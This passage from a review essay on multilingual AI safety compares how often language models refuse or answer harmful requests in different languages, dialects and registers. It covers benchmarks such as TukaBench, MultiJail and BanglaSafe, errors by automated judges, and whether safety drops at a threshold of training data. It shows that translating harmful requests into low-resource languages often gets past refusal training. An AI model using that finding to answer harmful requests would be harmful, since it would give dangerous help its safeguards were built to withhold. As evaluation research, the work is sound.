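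Such a reversal can rest on little evidence, as it does for Claude Sonnet 4. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, a ten-language study from November 2025, found that the model gave unsafe answers to 6.0% of the HarmBench requests in both English and Swahili, its two worst languages, and to 1.5% in Bengali. With 200 requests per language, that is 12 unsafe answers in English and three in Bengali. On a second set of 520 requests, the rates were 0.4% in English, 0.8% in Bengali and 1.5% in Swahili, so English no longer stood out. The difference for Grok is much larger and comes from far more answers.

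Nobody has explained why some models are least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. They doubt that the benchmarks' English origin is the cause, because it would affect every model family, yet the GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

### Lost refusals in African languages

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, tested for misunderstanding more broadly. They wrote or adapted harmful requests in English, and native speakers corrected machine translations of them into seven African languages. An automated judge, GPT-4.1, labelled each answer as harmful, refused or "deflected", which meant that the model neither helped nor refused. These are the results for 16 models, averaged over six of the African languages:

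| | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Deflected, English | Deflected, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Grok-4 | 23.1% | 9.0% | 72.1% | 78.7% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |

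On average, the models' refusal rate fell by about 15 percentage points, but harmful answers rose by only 1.4 points. Deflected answers made up the rest of the drop in refusals. The average safety gap was therefore 0.20, although the unsafe response rate had hardly changed.

Grok-4 refused more often in the African languages than in English, which supports the finding that some Grok models are less safe in English. Misunderstanding can't explain the extra refusals.

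Akinode and colleagues interpret most deflections as failures to understand. This is probably right for older models like GPT-3.5, whose deflection rate rose from 3.8% in English to 44.1%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English requests, and it must have understood nearly all of them. Some deflections are probably harmless answers that avoid the request without openly refusing it.

In some cases, better understanding led to more harmful answers, as in the earlier example of 30 misunderstood requests. Grok-4.3 deflected 27.4% of the locally written requests in Amharic, compared with 50.2% for the older Grok-3, but harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%.

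### When unsafe response rates are comparable

The sceptics also argue that tests in different languages may not measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that unsafe response rates can be meaningfully compared if both the rates stand for quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Their paper is about comparisons between AI systems and between methods of attacking them, but the same conditions apply to comparisons between languages.

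A comparison can fail the first condition if researchers count repeated attempts differently. Suppose that in English a model always answers the same five of 100 harmful requests, while in another language it has a 5% chance of answering any given request each time it is asked. If researchers ask each request once, the expected failure rate is 5% in both languages. If they ask each request ten times and count it as a failure when the model answers at least once, the expected rate stays at 5% in English but rises to about 40% in the other language (1 − 0.95^10).

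This could easily happen, because Zhang and colleagues found that answers in low-resource languages varied more between attempts. They avoided the problem by averaging the ten attempts. Reporting only the worst of the ten would have produced a larger gap from the same answers.

The second condition requires the harmful requests to actually be harmful in every language tested and the judge to make mistakes at about the same rate in each, neither of which is easy to achieve.

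### Mistranslated and culturally foreign requests

MultiJail uses human translations, but they still contain serious errors. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, or 11% in total. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming one up, and a question about selling drugs to children had become one about selling them medicine. These translations removed the original harm, so a model that answers them hasn't failed to recognise it.

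The hot-wiring request had some of the highest τ values in the study and was among the 15 most extreme cases in seven languages. Bad translations can therefore distort results for single requests, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ across all requests.

A good translation can still change how a request comes across. The researchers took 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme τ values and asked native speakers whether anything in them was foreign to their culture. The annotators found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a request in Bengali for someone's US Social Security number. Five of these also seemed less threatening or had a different tone. The sample was small and included only extreme cases, so it can't show how common the problem is.

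Laws differ between countries too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a joint test by government AI safety institutes, included a request in Cantonese about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotators judged the answers from the point of view of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired, so the request wasn't a violation.

*TukaBench* makes it possible to compare translated requests with local ones. One set consists of 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public English benchmark, with their Western context unchanged. In a second set, native speakers adapted the same requests to African settings, for example by naming real school exams in Uganda. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote a third set of 343 requests from scratch. Akinode and colleagues give separate results for nine models, which average out as follows:

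| Requests | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from JailbreakBench | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Adapted to African settings | 17.0% | 20.5% |
| Written in Nigeria | 22.5% | 20.0% |

The models gave more harmful answers to local requests than to translated ones, so a benchmark that only translates Western requests underestimates the risk. But most of the increase was in English. The rate of harmful answers was 9.5 percentage points higher in the African languages than in English for the translated requests, 3.5 points higher for the adapted ones and 2.5 points lower for those written in Nigeria. A possible reason is that developers have tested or trained their models on the English version of JailbreakBench, which would make the models look unusually safe in English.

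The reversal in the third set may come from how the researchers chose the requests. They first wrote them in English and removed any that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the filter may have favoured requests that work well in English. The second set had no such filter, though its requests contain more detail than the originals and aren't exact equivalents. Even so, the choice of requests seems to affect the size of the language gap as well as the overall rate of harmful answers.

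### Errors by automated judges

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's mistakes:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of harmful answers that the judge labels as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of other answers that it labels as harmful.

In their example, two systems both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. For the first system, the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones as harmful, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A fair comparison therefore requires the judge to have the same rate of each type of error on both systems, as well as the same overall accuracy.

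False positives matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests in both English and Amharic. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% in English, the measured rate is 10.8%. If the figures are 60% and 15% in Amharic, the measured rate is 19.5%. The model would seem almost twice as unsafe in Amharic, even though the judge missed more of the harmful Amharic answers.

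Judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others. For *TukaBench*, three native speakers in each of six languages labelled answers from five models. GPT-4.1 agreed with their majority label 80% of the time in Swahili, but only 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. In the joint test by government institutes, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, but no more than 5% of the Swahili ones. So judges don't always do worst in the languages with the least text.

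Their mistakes can hide a gap as well as create one. The most common disagreement in the joint test was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful details, which the judge often rated as safe. In *TukaBench*, native speakers labelled 33% of the sampled answers as harmful, whereas GPT-4.1 labelled an average of 18% as harmful for the same five models and six languages on the full set of requests. The sample had only 50 requests, which may have been harder than average. Still, the true increase in harmful answers could be well above 1.4 points.

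Other studies find that judges are unreliable. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often disagreed about the same answer, and that their consistency could depend on the answer's language and style. The judges were better at spotting violence than bad financial advice. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers 12 South Asian languages, agreement between the judge and human annotators was about 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, reports that some studies don't check their judges against human annotators.

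Refusals seem easier to judge than harm. When people checked 185 answers for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the labels from both automated judges matched theirs more often on whether the model had refused than on whether it had given harmful help. Refusal rates may therefore be more reliable than unsafe response rates, although they are less informative about the danger.

### Large gaps in open models

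Defenders of the coverage views can reply that Zhang and colleagues chose conditions in which coverage would matter least. They tested only commercially served models, which usually get a lot of safety training, and left out other open models because of the cost. Only three of their ten languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) were low-resource, and each has tens of millions of speakers.

Open models can have far larger gaps. In the ten-language study, Llama 3.1 8B answered 6.0% of the HarmBench requests unsafely in English and 54.0% in Bengali. Qwen 2.5 14B's rate was 2.0% in English and 39.5% in Swahili. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 4.0% in English and no more than 8.0% in any other language. The researchers didn't count incoherent answers as unsafe, so simple confusion can't explain the large gaps.

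Judge error is also an unlikely explanation for gaps of this size. If Llama's true rate of harmful answers in Bengali were 6%, as in English, the judge would have had to mislabel about half of the safe Bengali answers as harmful to reach 54%. The same judge found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to only 1.5% of the Bengali requests.

The difference between open and commercial models has exceptions, however. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, gave harmful answers to 26.1% of the *TukaBench* requests in English and 15.6% in the African languages. Hawkins and colleagues also found that, before any further training, their small open models usually complied with harmful requests less often in languages other than English, perhaps because the models were less capable in those languages.

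Claude Haiku 4.5 shows why the choice of languages matters. It was one of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, and none of their Claude configurations gave unsafe answers more than 4.4% of the time on average over the ten languages. On the translated requests in *TukaBench*, its rates of harmful answers were:

| English | Amharic | Swahili | Hausa | Igbo | Chichewa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
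| 2% | 8% | 11% | 34% | 34% | 47% | 58% |

Akinode and colleagues class Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba as having the least text of these languages, and Swahili as having the most among the African ones. The results fit the coverage views fairly well, although the rate in Hausa is higher than expected for a second-tier language. The averages from the ten-language test did not show such a problem. But the gap was much smaller for the requests written in Nigeria, for which Haiku's rate was 22.7% in English and 40.2% in Yoruba.

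### Coverage and the choice of model

Coverage still seems to matter in Zhang and colleagues' results. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, they found that 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. However, knowing only a request's language barely helped predict whether a particular answer would be safe.

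The evidence that poor coverage reduces refusals is stronger than the evidence that it increases harmful answers. In *TukaBench*, 14 of the 16 models refused less often in the African languages than in English, but only ten gave more harmful answers. If a language has little training text, a forecaster can therefore expect fewer refusals, but needs to know much more about the model to predict what it will do instead. On the translated requests in Yoruba, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers 7% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 58% of the time, although both come from the same company.

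## Whether safety drops at a threshold or gradually

If safety collapsed below a fixed level of coverage, a developer could find that level and treat every language beneath it as unsafe until tested, whereas a gradual decline means estimating the loss for each language. Several researchers report a threshold, but they use the word for three different things. A model may suddenly stop learning something when it makes up too little of the training data. A score inside the model may fall smoothly past a fixed cut-off, so that refusals drop steeply even though what the model learned changed gradually. Or researchers may sort languages into a few tiers and mistake a difference between the tiers' averages for a sudden drop.

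If a safety score falls smoothly as training data gets scarcer, a forecaster can measure it in well-covered languages and extend the trend to thinly covered ones. This doesn't work if the score drops sharply at a threshold, because results above the threshold don't show that a drop is coming.

### A jump in what a model learns

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for real jumps. The researchers invented up to 2.56 million people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They used software to turn these facts into biographies with varied wording, then mixed the biographies into ordinary web text. After training a model on the mixture, they gave it the start of a sentence about one of the people and checked whether it completed the fact exactly.

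They trained models with 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, using 1.28 million of the biographies. When biographies made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the mixture, accuracy was close to zero. At 40%, it was about 80%. The researchers tried no shares between 30% and 40%, so the rise could be less abrupt than it looks. They used smaller steps for models with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies:

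| Biographies' share of the mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

These are averages over three training runs, which differed by only a few percentage points. The small models' results stay flat for a long stretch, then climb fairly steeply.

Much longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, one of the small models learned almost none of the biographies even after training on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the usual amount, in which each biography appeared about 3,000 times. At high shares, halving the share roughly doubled the training a model needed to reach a given accuracy. Below about 40%, the amount needed grew far faster.

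Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited capacity. Training pushes a model to store whatever reduces its overall loss the most. Storing a little more about the biographies reduces that loss in proportion to r × p, where r is the biographies' share of the mixture and p is the frequency of each fact within the biographies.

The alternative is to store more about web text. If M is the model's capacity, its loss on web text is roughly

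web loss = C + A / M^α

where C, A and α are constants. An extra unit of capacity reduces this loss by αA / M^(α+1), which gets smaller as the model grows, because a large model has already stored the most useful patterns. Web text makes up 1 − r of the mixture, so the biographies are worth learning only if

r × p > (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

All the biographies are equally frequent, so they all become worth learning at about the same point, which is why accuracy jumps. For small shares, the formula simplifies to a power law:

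critical share ∝ 1 / (p × M^(α+1))

Larger models therefore learn facts that smaller ones ignore. The researchers measured α at about 0.283 for their web text, so doubling a model's size should divide the critical frequency of a fact by about 2.4. To check this, they trained models on 10,000 biographies, some far more common than others, and looked for the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. Doubling the model's size divided that frequency by about 2.2, close to the prediction.

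Facts about real people and places show a similar pattern. Gu and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears online, and found that larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families could answer questions on more obscure subjects. The rate of improvement differed between the families.

### Why a threshold for facts need not apply to languages

These experiments concern facts rather than refusal, and the researchers gave the models no safety training or harmful requests. They found a similar jump in a simple mathematical task, calculating the slope of the line between two points, so the effect isn't limited to memorised facts. But refusal is a general behaviour, so a model doesn't have to memorise each harmful request separately. Developers usually teach refusal after pretraining, and it can carry over between languages.

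The results also seem to conflict with the fixed-budget experiments described earlier and the added-English runs that accompanied them, which suggested that a language's token count matters more than its share. For the biographies, raising the token count 16-fold at the same share had almost no effect.

The critical share of 30% to 40% was specific to one set of biographies. Whether a model learns a fact depends on how often that fact appears relative to everything else in the mixture. In the experiment with only 10,000 biographies, the models learned the most common ones even though biographies made up just 1% of the mixture. Gu and colleagues also improved accuracy by removing some of the biographies. When they kept half of the 1.28 million and left the total share unchanged, each remaining biography appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5%,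 accuracy was still near zero.

Some parts of a language are much more common than others, unlike a list of unrelated, equally rare facts. The common words and grammatical endings of Swahili recur in almost every sentence, so they are probably worth learning even if Swahili is a tiny share of the training data. As that share falls, a model would stop learning rarer words and facts at different points. For this reason, Gu and colleagues expect jumps to be harder to see in real, varied data, although a single fact may still have a threshold.

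The theory also assumes that the biographies and the web text have no information in common. Languages do share information, so a model that already knows a lot of English needs less capacity to learn Swahili. Finally, the multilingual experiments used larger models. If the measured power law held between 410 million and 3 billion parameters, the larger model could learn facts that are about ten times rarer.

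Individual thresholds can add up to a gradual decline. Suppose that recognising the harm in 100 requests takes 100 different pieces of knowledge, and that the model abruptly loses each piece when a language's share of the training data falls below some threshold. If those thresholds are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1% and 0.01%, the model would have all 100 pieces in a language with a 1% share, 50 in one with 0.1%, and none in one with 0.01%. If it refuses only when it recognises the harm, refusals would fall steadily as the share shrinks. A test of a single kind of harm might show a sudden drop that a broader test would average out.

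### A smooth score and a fixed cut-off

Refusals can also fall steeply when everything the model learns changes smoothly. Suppose that a model refuses any request with a harmfulness score above zero. In each language, the scores of harmful requests follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 2 in a language with 10% of the training data, and it falls by 1 every time the share falls tenfold:

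mean score = 3 + log₁₀(share)

refusal rate = Φ(mean score)

Here the share is a fraction, so 10% is 0.1, and Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

| Share of training data | Mean score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 98% |
| 1% | 1 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.01% | −1 | 16% |

The refusal rate fell by 14 percentage points with the first tenfold drop in share of the training data, and by 34 points with each of the next two. The mean score fell by the same amount at every step, although a reader might conclude from the refusal rates alone that safety training stops working somewhere below 1%.

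The drop can be much steeper if the scores vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, the refusal rate would fall from 98% to 2% as the share fell from about 0.3% to about 0.03%. The drop would be abrupt on any graph and for users, but a forecaster who had measured the scores could still have predicted it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, gives the general form of this argument. It defines a yes-or-no ability as the probability that an underlying score exceeds a threshold, and points out that this probability can change sharply even when the distribution of scores changes smoothly.

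Real models show some signs of the same process. Aziz and colleagues found that harmfulness scores shift downward in low-resource languages. In a test of Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova measured both how clearly the model internally separated harmful from harmless requests and how often it complied. Her separation measure, the silhouette score, is 1 for two tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters that overlap.

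| Language | Separation | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

Belarusian and Yoruba lie between the extremes, so the languages don't divide neatly into a safe group and an unsafe one. From English to Belarusian, separation falls by 0.187 and compliance rises by 20 percentage points. From Belarusian to Tajik, separation falls by only 0.104, but compliance rises by 67 points. A smoothly changing score passing a cut-off would produce this kind of acceleration, but five languages are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

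A low score may not be the only problem. When Ivanova added the English refusal direction to the model's activations, compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. This may not have raised the score enough in those two languages, or the model may lack something else it needs to refuse in them.

### Single languages behind the tier averages

An average over a tier can make a gradual decline look like a step. Aziz and colleagues reported results for each of 23 languages, which makes it possible to check for this. Llama 3.1 8B's average refusal rate was 37 percentage points lower in the low-resource tier than in the medium-resource tier. But the model refused 50.5% of harmful requests in Korean, a medium-resource language, and 44.8% in Khmer, a low-resource one. Rates within the low-resource tier ranged from Khmer's 44.8% down to 9.8% in Amharic, and that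 35-point range is about as large as the gap between the two averages.

Gemma 2 9B shows no break at the boundary either. Its lowest rate in the medium tier was 88.3%, in Korean, and its highest in the low tier was 86.2%, in Swahili. Qwen 2.5 7B does have a gap, with no language between Hindi at 66.3% and Yoruba at 43.5%. This could be a threshold, but all six low-resource languages probably have far less web text than Hindi, and a smooth decline would also leave a gap if the test included no languages with amounts in between.

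### A reported break between two tiers

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) make the most explicit claim of a threshold across many languages. They translated 385 harmful English requests and made three further versions of each by mixing languages, changing the script, or translating back and forth. They also wrote a matching harmless version of every request. The benchmark covers 18 languages in four tiers, with Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese in the second and Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili in the third.

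Ifebi and colleagues report that three models mostly refused in the first two tiers, followed by a sharp change in the third. Their percentages are easy to misread as shares of requests. Each of the second and third tiers has four languages and four versions, or 16 combinations, and the first has 20. Every figure matches a whole number of combinations:

| Model | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
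|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% (16 of 20) | 75% (12 of 16) | 31% (5 of 16) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% (16 of 20) | 88% (14 of 16) | 50% (8 of 16) |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% (15 of 20) | 75% (12 of 16) | 31% (5 of 16) |

The percentages therefore almost certainly show the share of combinations classed as mostly refusing, and the drop from 75% to 31% means seven fewer combinations were classed that way. Because this is a yes-or-no measure, combinations with 55% and 45% refusals could be classed differently, so a small difference in behaviour could produce a large difference in the table.

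Under plain translation, the results for individual languages follow the tiers only loosely. Llama failed to refuse 15% of the requests in Hindi, a third-tier language, compared with an average of about 8% in the first tier. In the lowest tier, it failed to refuse 97% to 100% in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic. The average for that tier was nearly 80%, which implies an average of only about 50% for its other two languages, Javanese and Guaraní.

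Swahili is an outlier in the third tier. Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the Swahili requests and Aya 95%, although Aya's other results changed more gradually from tier to tier. Aziz and colleagues put Swahili in their lowest tier. Doing the same in *Minionese* would raise the third-tier figure to at most 42% for Llama and Aya and 67% for Qwen, so Swahili could account for only part of the break.

The boundary between the tiers doesn't closely follow the amount of web text either. By the Common Crawl shares quoted earlier, Indonesian has more text than Korean or Arabic, but *Minionese* places it a tier below them. A sharp drop in safety between these tiers is therefore hard to translate into a threshold share of text. The altered versions make this harder still, because a model's reaction to a change of script depends heavily on the language's usual script.

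Ifebi and colleagues report that Aya complied in 95% of cases in the lowest tier, or 19 of 20 combinations, but this figure looks wrong. They also report that Aya's average failure rate for plain translation in that tier was about 35%, so at most three of the five languages can be above 50%. In one altered version of the Yoruba requests, the rate was 0%.

The benchmark also counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a failure. A software filter first removed incoherent answers, but it checked only their language, characters and length. A fluent but off-topic answer would pass the filter and count as compliance. The break could therefore be partly due to models failing to understand the requests, and it doesn't show how often they gave harmful help.

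The measurements of the models' activations are more informative. For each language, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes' AUC was at least 0.85 in all three upper tiers. It was lower in the lowest tier, and for Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance (0.5) in the models' later layers.

The models still separated harmful from harmless requests well in the third tier, where their refusals dropped, so a sudden failure to learn what is harmful can't explain a break at that point. Ifebi and colleagues think the signal becomes too weak to trigger a refusal, which would be a fixed cut-off like the one in the worked example. The decline in the lowest tier is more likely to reflect a real loss of recognition, but the results cover too few languages to show whether that loss is sudden.

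Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above chance in Yoruba for two of the same models. The results may differ because their harmless requests also differed from the harmful ones in topic and vocabulary. In *Minionese*, each harmless request has nearly the same wording as a harmful one, which makes the task harder and probably a better test of whether the model recognises harm.

### Fifteen requests in five languages

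*The Cliff Below Which Safety Training Vanishes* (2026), an online account of a pilot study by a native Somali speaker, makes a bolder claim from much less data. The researcher gave Llama 3 8B 15 harmful requests in each of five languages and ranked the languages with an index that combined each language's amount of web text, tokens per word and benchmark coverage.

| Language | Resource index | Refused |
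|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 15 of 15 |
| French | 0.62 | 15 of 15 |
| Arabic | −0.18 | 14 of 15 |
| Swahili | −0.40 | 7 of 15 |
| Somali | −1.02 | 0 of 15 |

A smooth curve fits the results in all five languages. If the cut-off formula from the worked example is fitted to the Arabic and Swahili results alone, with the index in place of the share, it predicts almost 100% in English and French and almost 0% in Somali. The researcher argues that the results show a threshold because gradual decay would look like 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, but a gradual decline needn't be a straight line.

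The sample is also too small to locate a threshold. Seven refusals out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 73%, and no refusals out of 15 with a true rate of up to about 20%. Dahir's larger Somali test found a refusal rate of 7% for the next version of the model. The rank correlation between the index and the refusal rate was 0.97 in the pilot, but a sudden drop and a gradual decline would both put the languages in this order.

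In Somali, the model complied with five requests and failed to understand the other ten. It answered one request, about attacking a car's computer, with a passage about "the technology of my clothes". The pilot's unsafe response rate in Somali was therefore about 33%, and most of the missing refusals were failures to understand. The researcher describes the study as illustrative and lists its limitations, including unverified translations and a single model. The data show that Llama 3 8B rarely refuses in Somali, but they can't show how its refusal rate falls from 100% to zero.

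### Do yes-or-no measures create the jumps?

Researchers have had a similar argument about model size. By 2022, some had noticed that language models seemed to acquire certain abilities suddenly as they grew, and called these abilities emergent. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the models.

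Their main example is arithmetic. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability q, its accuracy is q⁵.

| Probability of getting a digit right | Accuracy on five-digit answers |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

When an answer counts only if every digit is right, accuracy stays low as models grow and then rises sharply, even if the probability of getting each digit right improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far GPT-3 models' answers were from the correct ones, the improvement looked gradual. Small models that had seemed unable to do the task also did better than chance when tested on more questions. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither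 of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

The same objection applies to refusals. A judge labels each answer as a refusal or not, which hides whether the model was close to refusing. Small tests add to the problem, because with 15 requests the measured refusal rate can't fall between 0% and 6.7%.

Biography completions also counted only if they matched the fact exactly, which could make gradual learning look sudden. Gu and colleagues checked for this by measuring the models' loss on biography text, which falls even when a model gets only slightly closer to the right answer. The loss also changed abruptly, which is good evidence that the learning itself was abrupt, at least for equally rare facts in an artificial dataset.

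Other researchers have found jumps that remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that partly trained models began to improve on two sets of exam questions only once their pretraining loss had fallen below a certain point. This held whether the researchers counted correct answers or used the probability the model gave to each correct answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this debate, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. In some of the remaining cases, repeated training runs split into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

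Nobody has established whether safety drops at a threshold or gradually. A steep drop in refusals is equally dangerous even if a continuous measure of safety falls smoothly, because a user either gets help with a harmful request or doesn't. The continuous measure is useful in practice as a warning, because it may start to fall while the refusal rate is still high.

### Measurements that would tell a threshold from a slope

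Researchers could distinguish a jump in learning from a fixed cut-off by measuring refusals, harmfulness scores and comprehension in the same languages. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Measurement | Jump in learning | Smooth score with a fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harmfulness score as coverage falls | Drops abruptly | Falls steadily |
| AUC of the scores | Drops abruptly | Can stay high after refusals fall |
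| Effect of raising the scores artificially | Restores few appropriate refusals | Restores most refusals of harmful requests |
| Longer training at the same low share | Helps very little | Should help if scores depend on token count |

To rule out an effect of grouping, researchers need results for individual languages close to the suspected threshold. In the worked example, refusals fall from 84% at a share of 1% to 16% at 0.01%. If the decline were smooth, the refusal rate would be about 68% at a share of 0.3%, 50% at 0.1% and 30% at 0.03%. If there were a sudden drop, the rates in between would stay close to 84% or 16%. With 200 requests per language, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points, small enough to tell these patterns apart. Researchers can also do a quick check on existing data by moving the tier boundaries, since a real threshold should not move with them.

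Researchers have to measure comprehension for each request, because a sudden loss of understanding could look like a sudden loss of safety. Nawal and colleagues did this in their study of models that fetch web pages, leaving out requests about copyright. In the smallest models, the rate of harmful answers to requests they understood was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the lower-resource languages. For requests they didn't understand, it fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. The overall rate combined these two patterns, so how suddenly it changed would depend on how quickly the models lost the ability to understand requests.

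In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of requests in all nine language configurations. Researchers can't tell from refusal rates this close to 100% whether the underlying signal is falling, so they would need a continuous measure or a model that refuses less consistently.

Comparing languages will always leave some doubt, because languages differ in more than coverage. The pretraining experiment proposed earlier would avoid this problem by using copies of one model that differ only in their share of a single language. To look for a threshold, researchers would need perhaps eight closely spaced shares and several training runs at each. They should also train one of the low-share copies for much longer on new text in that language, since the extra training in the biography experiments only repeated the same text.

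## Whether the pattern holds for dialects, registers and subject areas

Training data also covers each language unevenly, with more text in some dialects (the varieties used in a region or community) and registers (the styles used in a setting, such as a newspaper report or a message to a friend) than in others. If having little training text makes a model less safe in some languages, it might do the same in some dialects and registers, so a forecaster could look for weak spots within English.

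Hardly anyone counts dialects or registers in training data. The software that sorts web pages by language labels a page as English or Bengali but doesn't record whether it is formal or casual. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) made one of the few counts in *Data Caricatures*, searching 12 mostly English pretraining corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The classifier they used, which estimates which group's English a text resembles, labelled 0.07% of the documents in C4, a widely used web corpus, as African American Language, compared with 0.007% in RedPajama and 0.18% in RedPajama-v2.

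These shares are small, and the true shares may be smaller. Native speakers who checked texts from C4 found features of the dialect in 44.7% of those the classifier had rated 50 to 60% likely to contain it, but in only 23.0% of those rated above 90%. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and artists' names.

Developers' filters also change the share of African American Language in training data. C4's list of banned words reduced its share from 0.11% to 0.07%, and most of the 16 quality filters that Deas and colleagues tested were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language. A count based on the unfiltered web would therefore overestimate how much of the dialect a model was trained on.

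### What each view predicts for registers

Registers are still a useful test, because a register can be common in pretraining yet almost absent from safety training. Newspaper prose is probably an example, since there is a lot of it online but safety training consists largely of requests that people type to a chatbot.

If a register's share of the training data predicts safety, a model should be safer when a request resembles newspaper prose than when it resembles a casual message. Token counts lead to the same prediction, because two registers in one corpus rank the same way by share and by count, although transfer from English might help with casual text that borrows many English words. If safety depends on the safety training examples instead, the model should be safer with casual requests, because they look more like the examples used to train it to refuse. If most of the gap comes from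 differences between models and tests, the result should depend on the model and on how researchers worded the requests.

### Formal and colloquial Bengali

*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in Bengali. Its benchmark, BanglaSafe, has 879 requests covering 17 kinds of harm, each tied to a Bangladeshi law or a documented local source. A native speaker wrote 309 of them, drawing on court reporting and charities' case files. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, and native speakers reviewed them line by line.

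The requests describe the same harmful acts in five ways, two in English and three in Bengali. The researchers gave them to 18 models and collected 15,822 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted these into refusals, discussions of law or policy, partial help (such as naming the tactics criminals use) and fully harmful answers.

| Version of the request | Partial help or fully harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|
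| English, direct | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, from a researcher | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Formal Bengali, newspaper style | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Colloquial Bengali, to a friend | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Official Bengali, from an institution | 55.7% | 14.0% |

Models gave at least partial help 17 percentage points more often in formal Bengali than in colloquial Bengali. Of the 18 models, 17 helped more often in formal Bengali, and the exception was a very small model that rarely gave harmful help in either register.

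This result is the opposite of what the data share view predicts, because edited news prose is probably the better represented of the two registers in Bengali corpora, though nobody has counted them. Models may give more useful answers in formal Bengali because they handle it better. If so, a larger share of the data would make a model better at both recognising harm and doing it, and the share alone wouldn't predict which effect was stronger.

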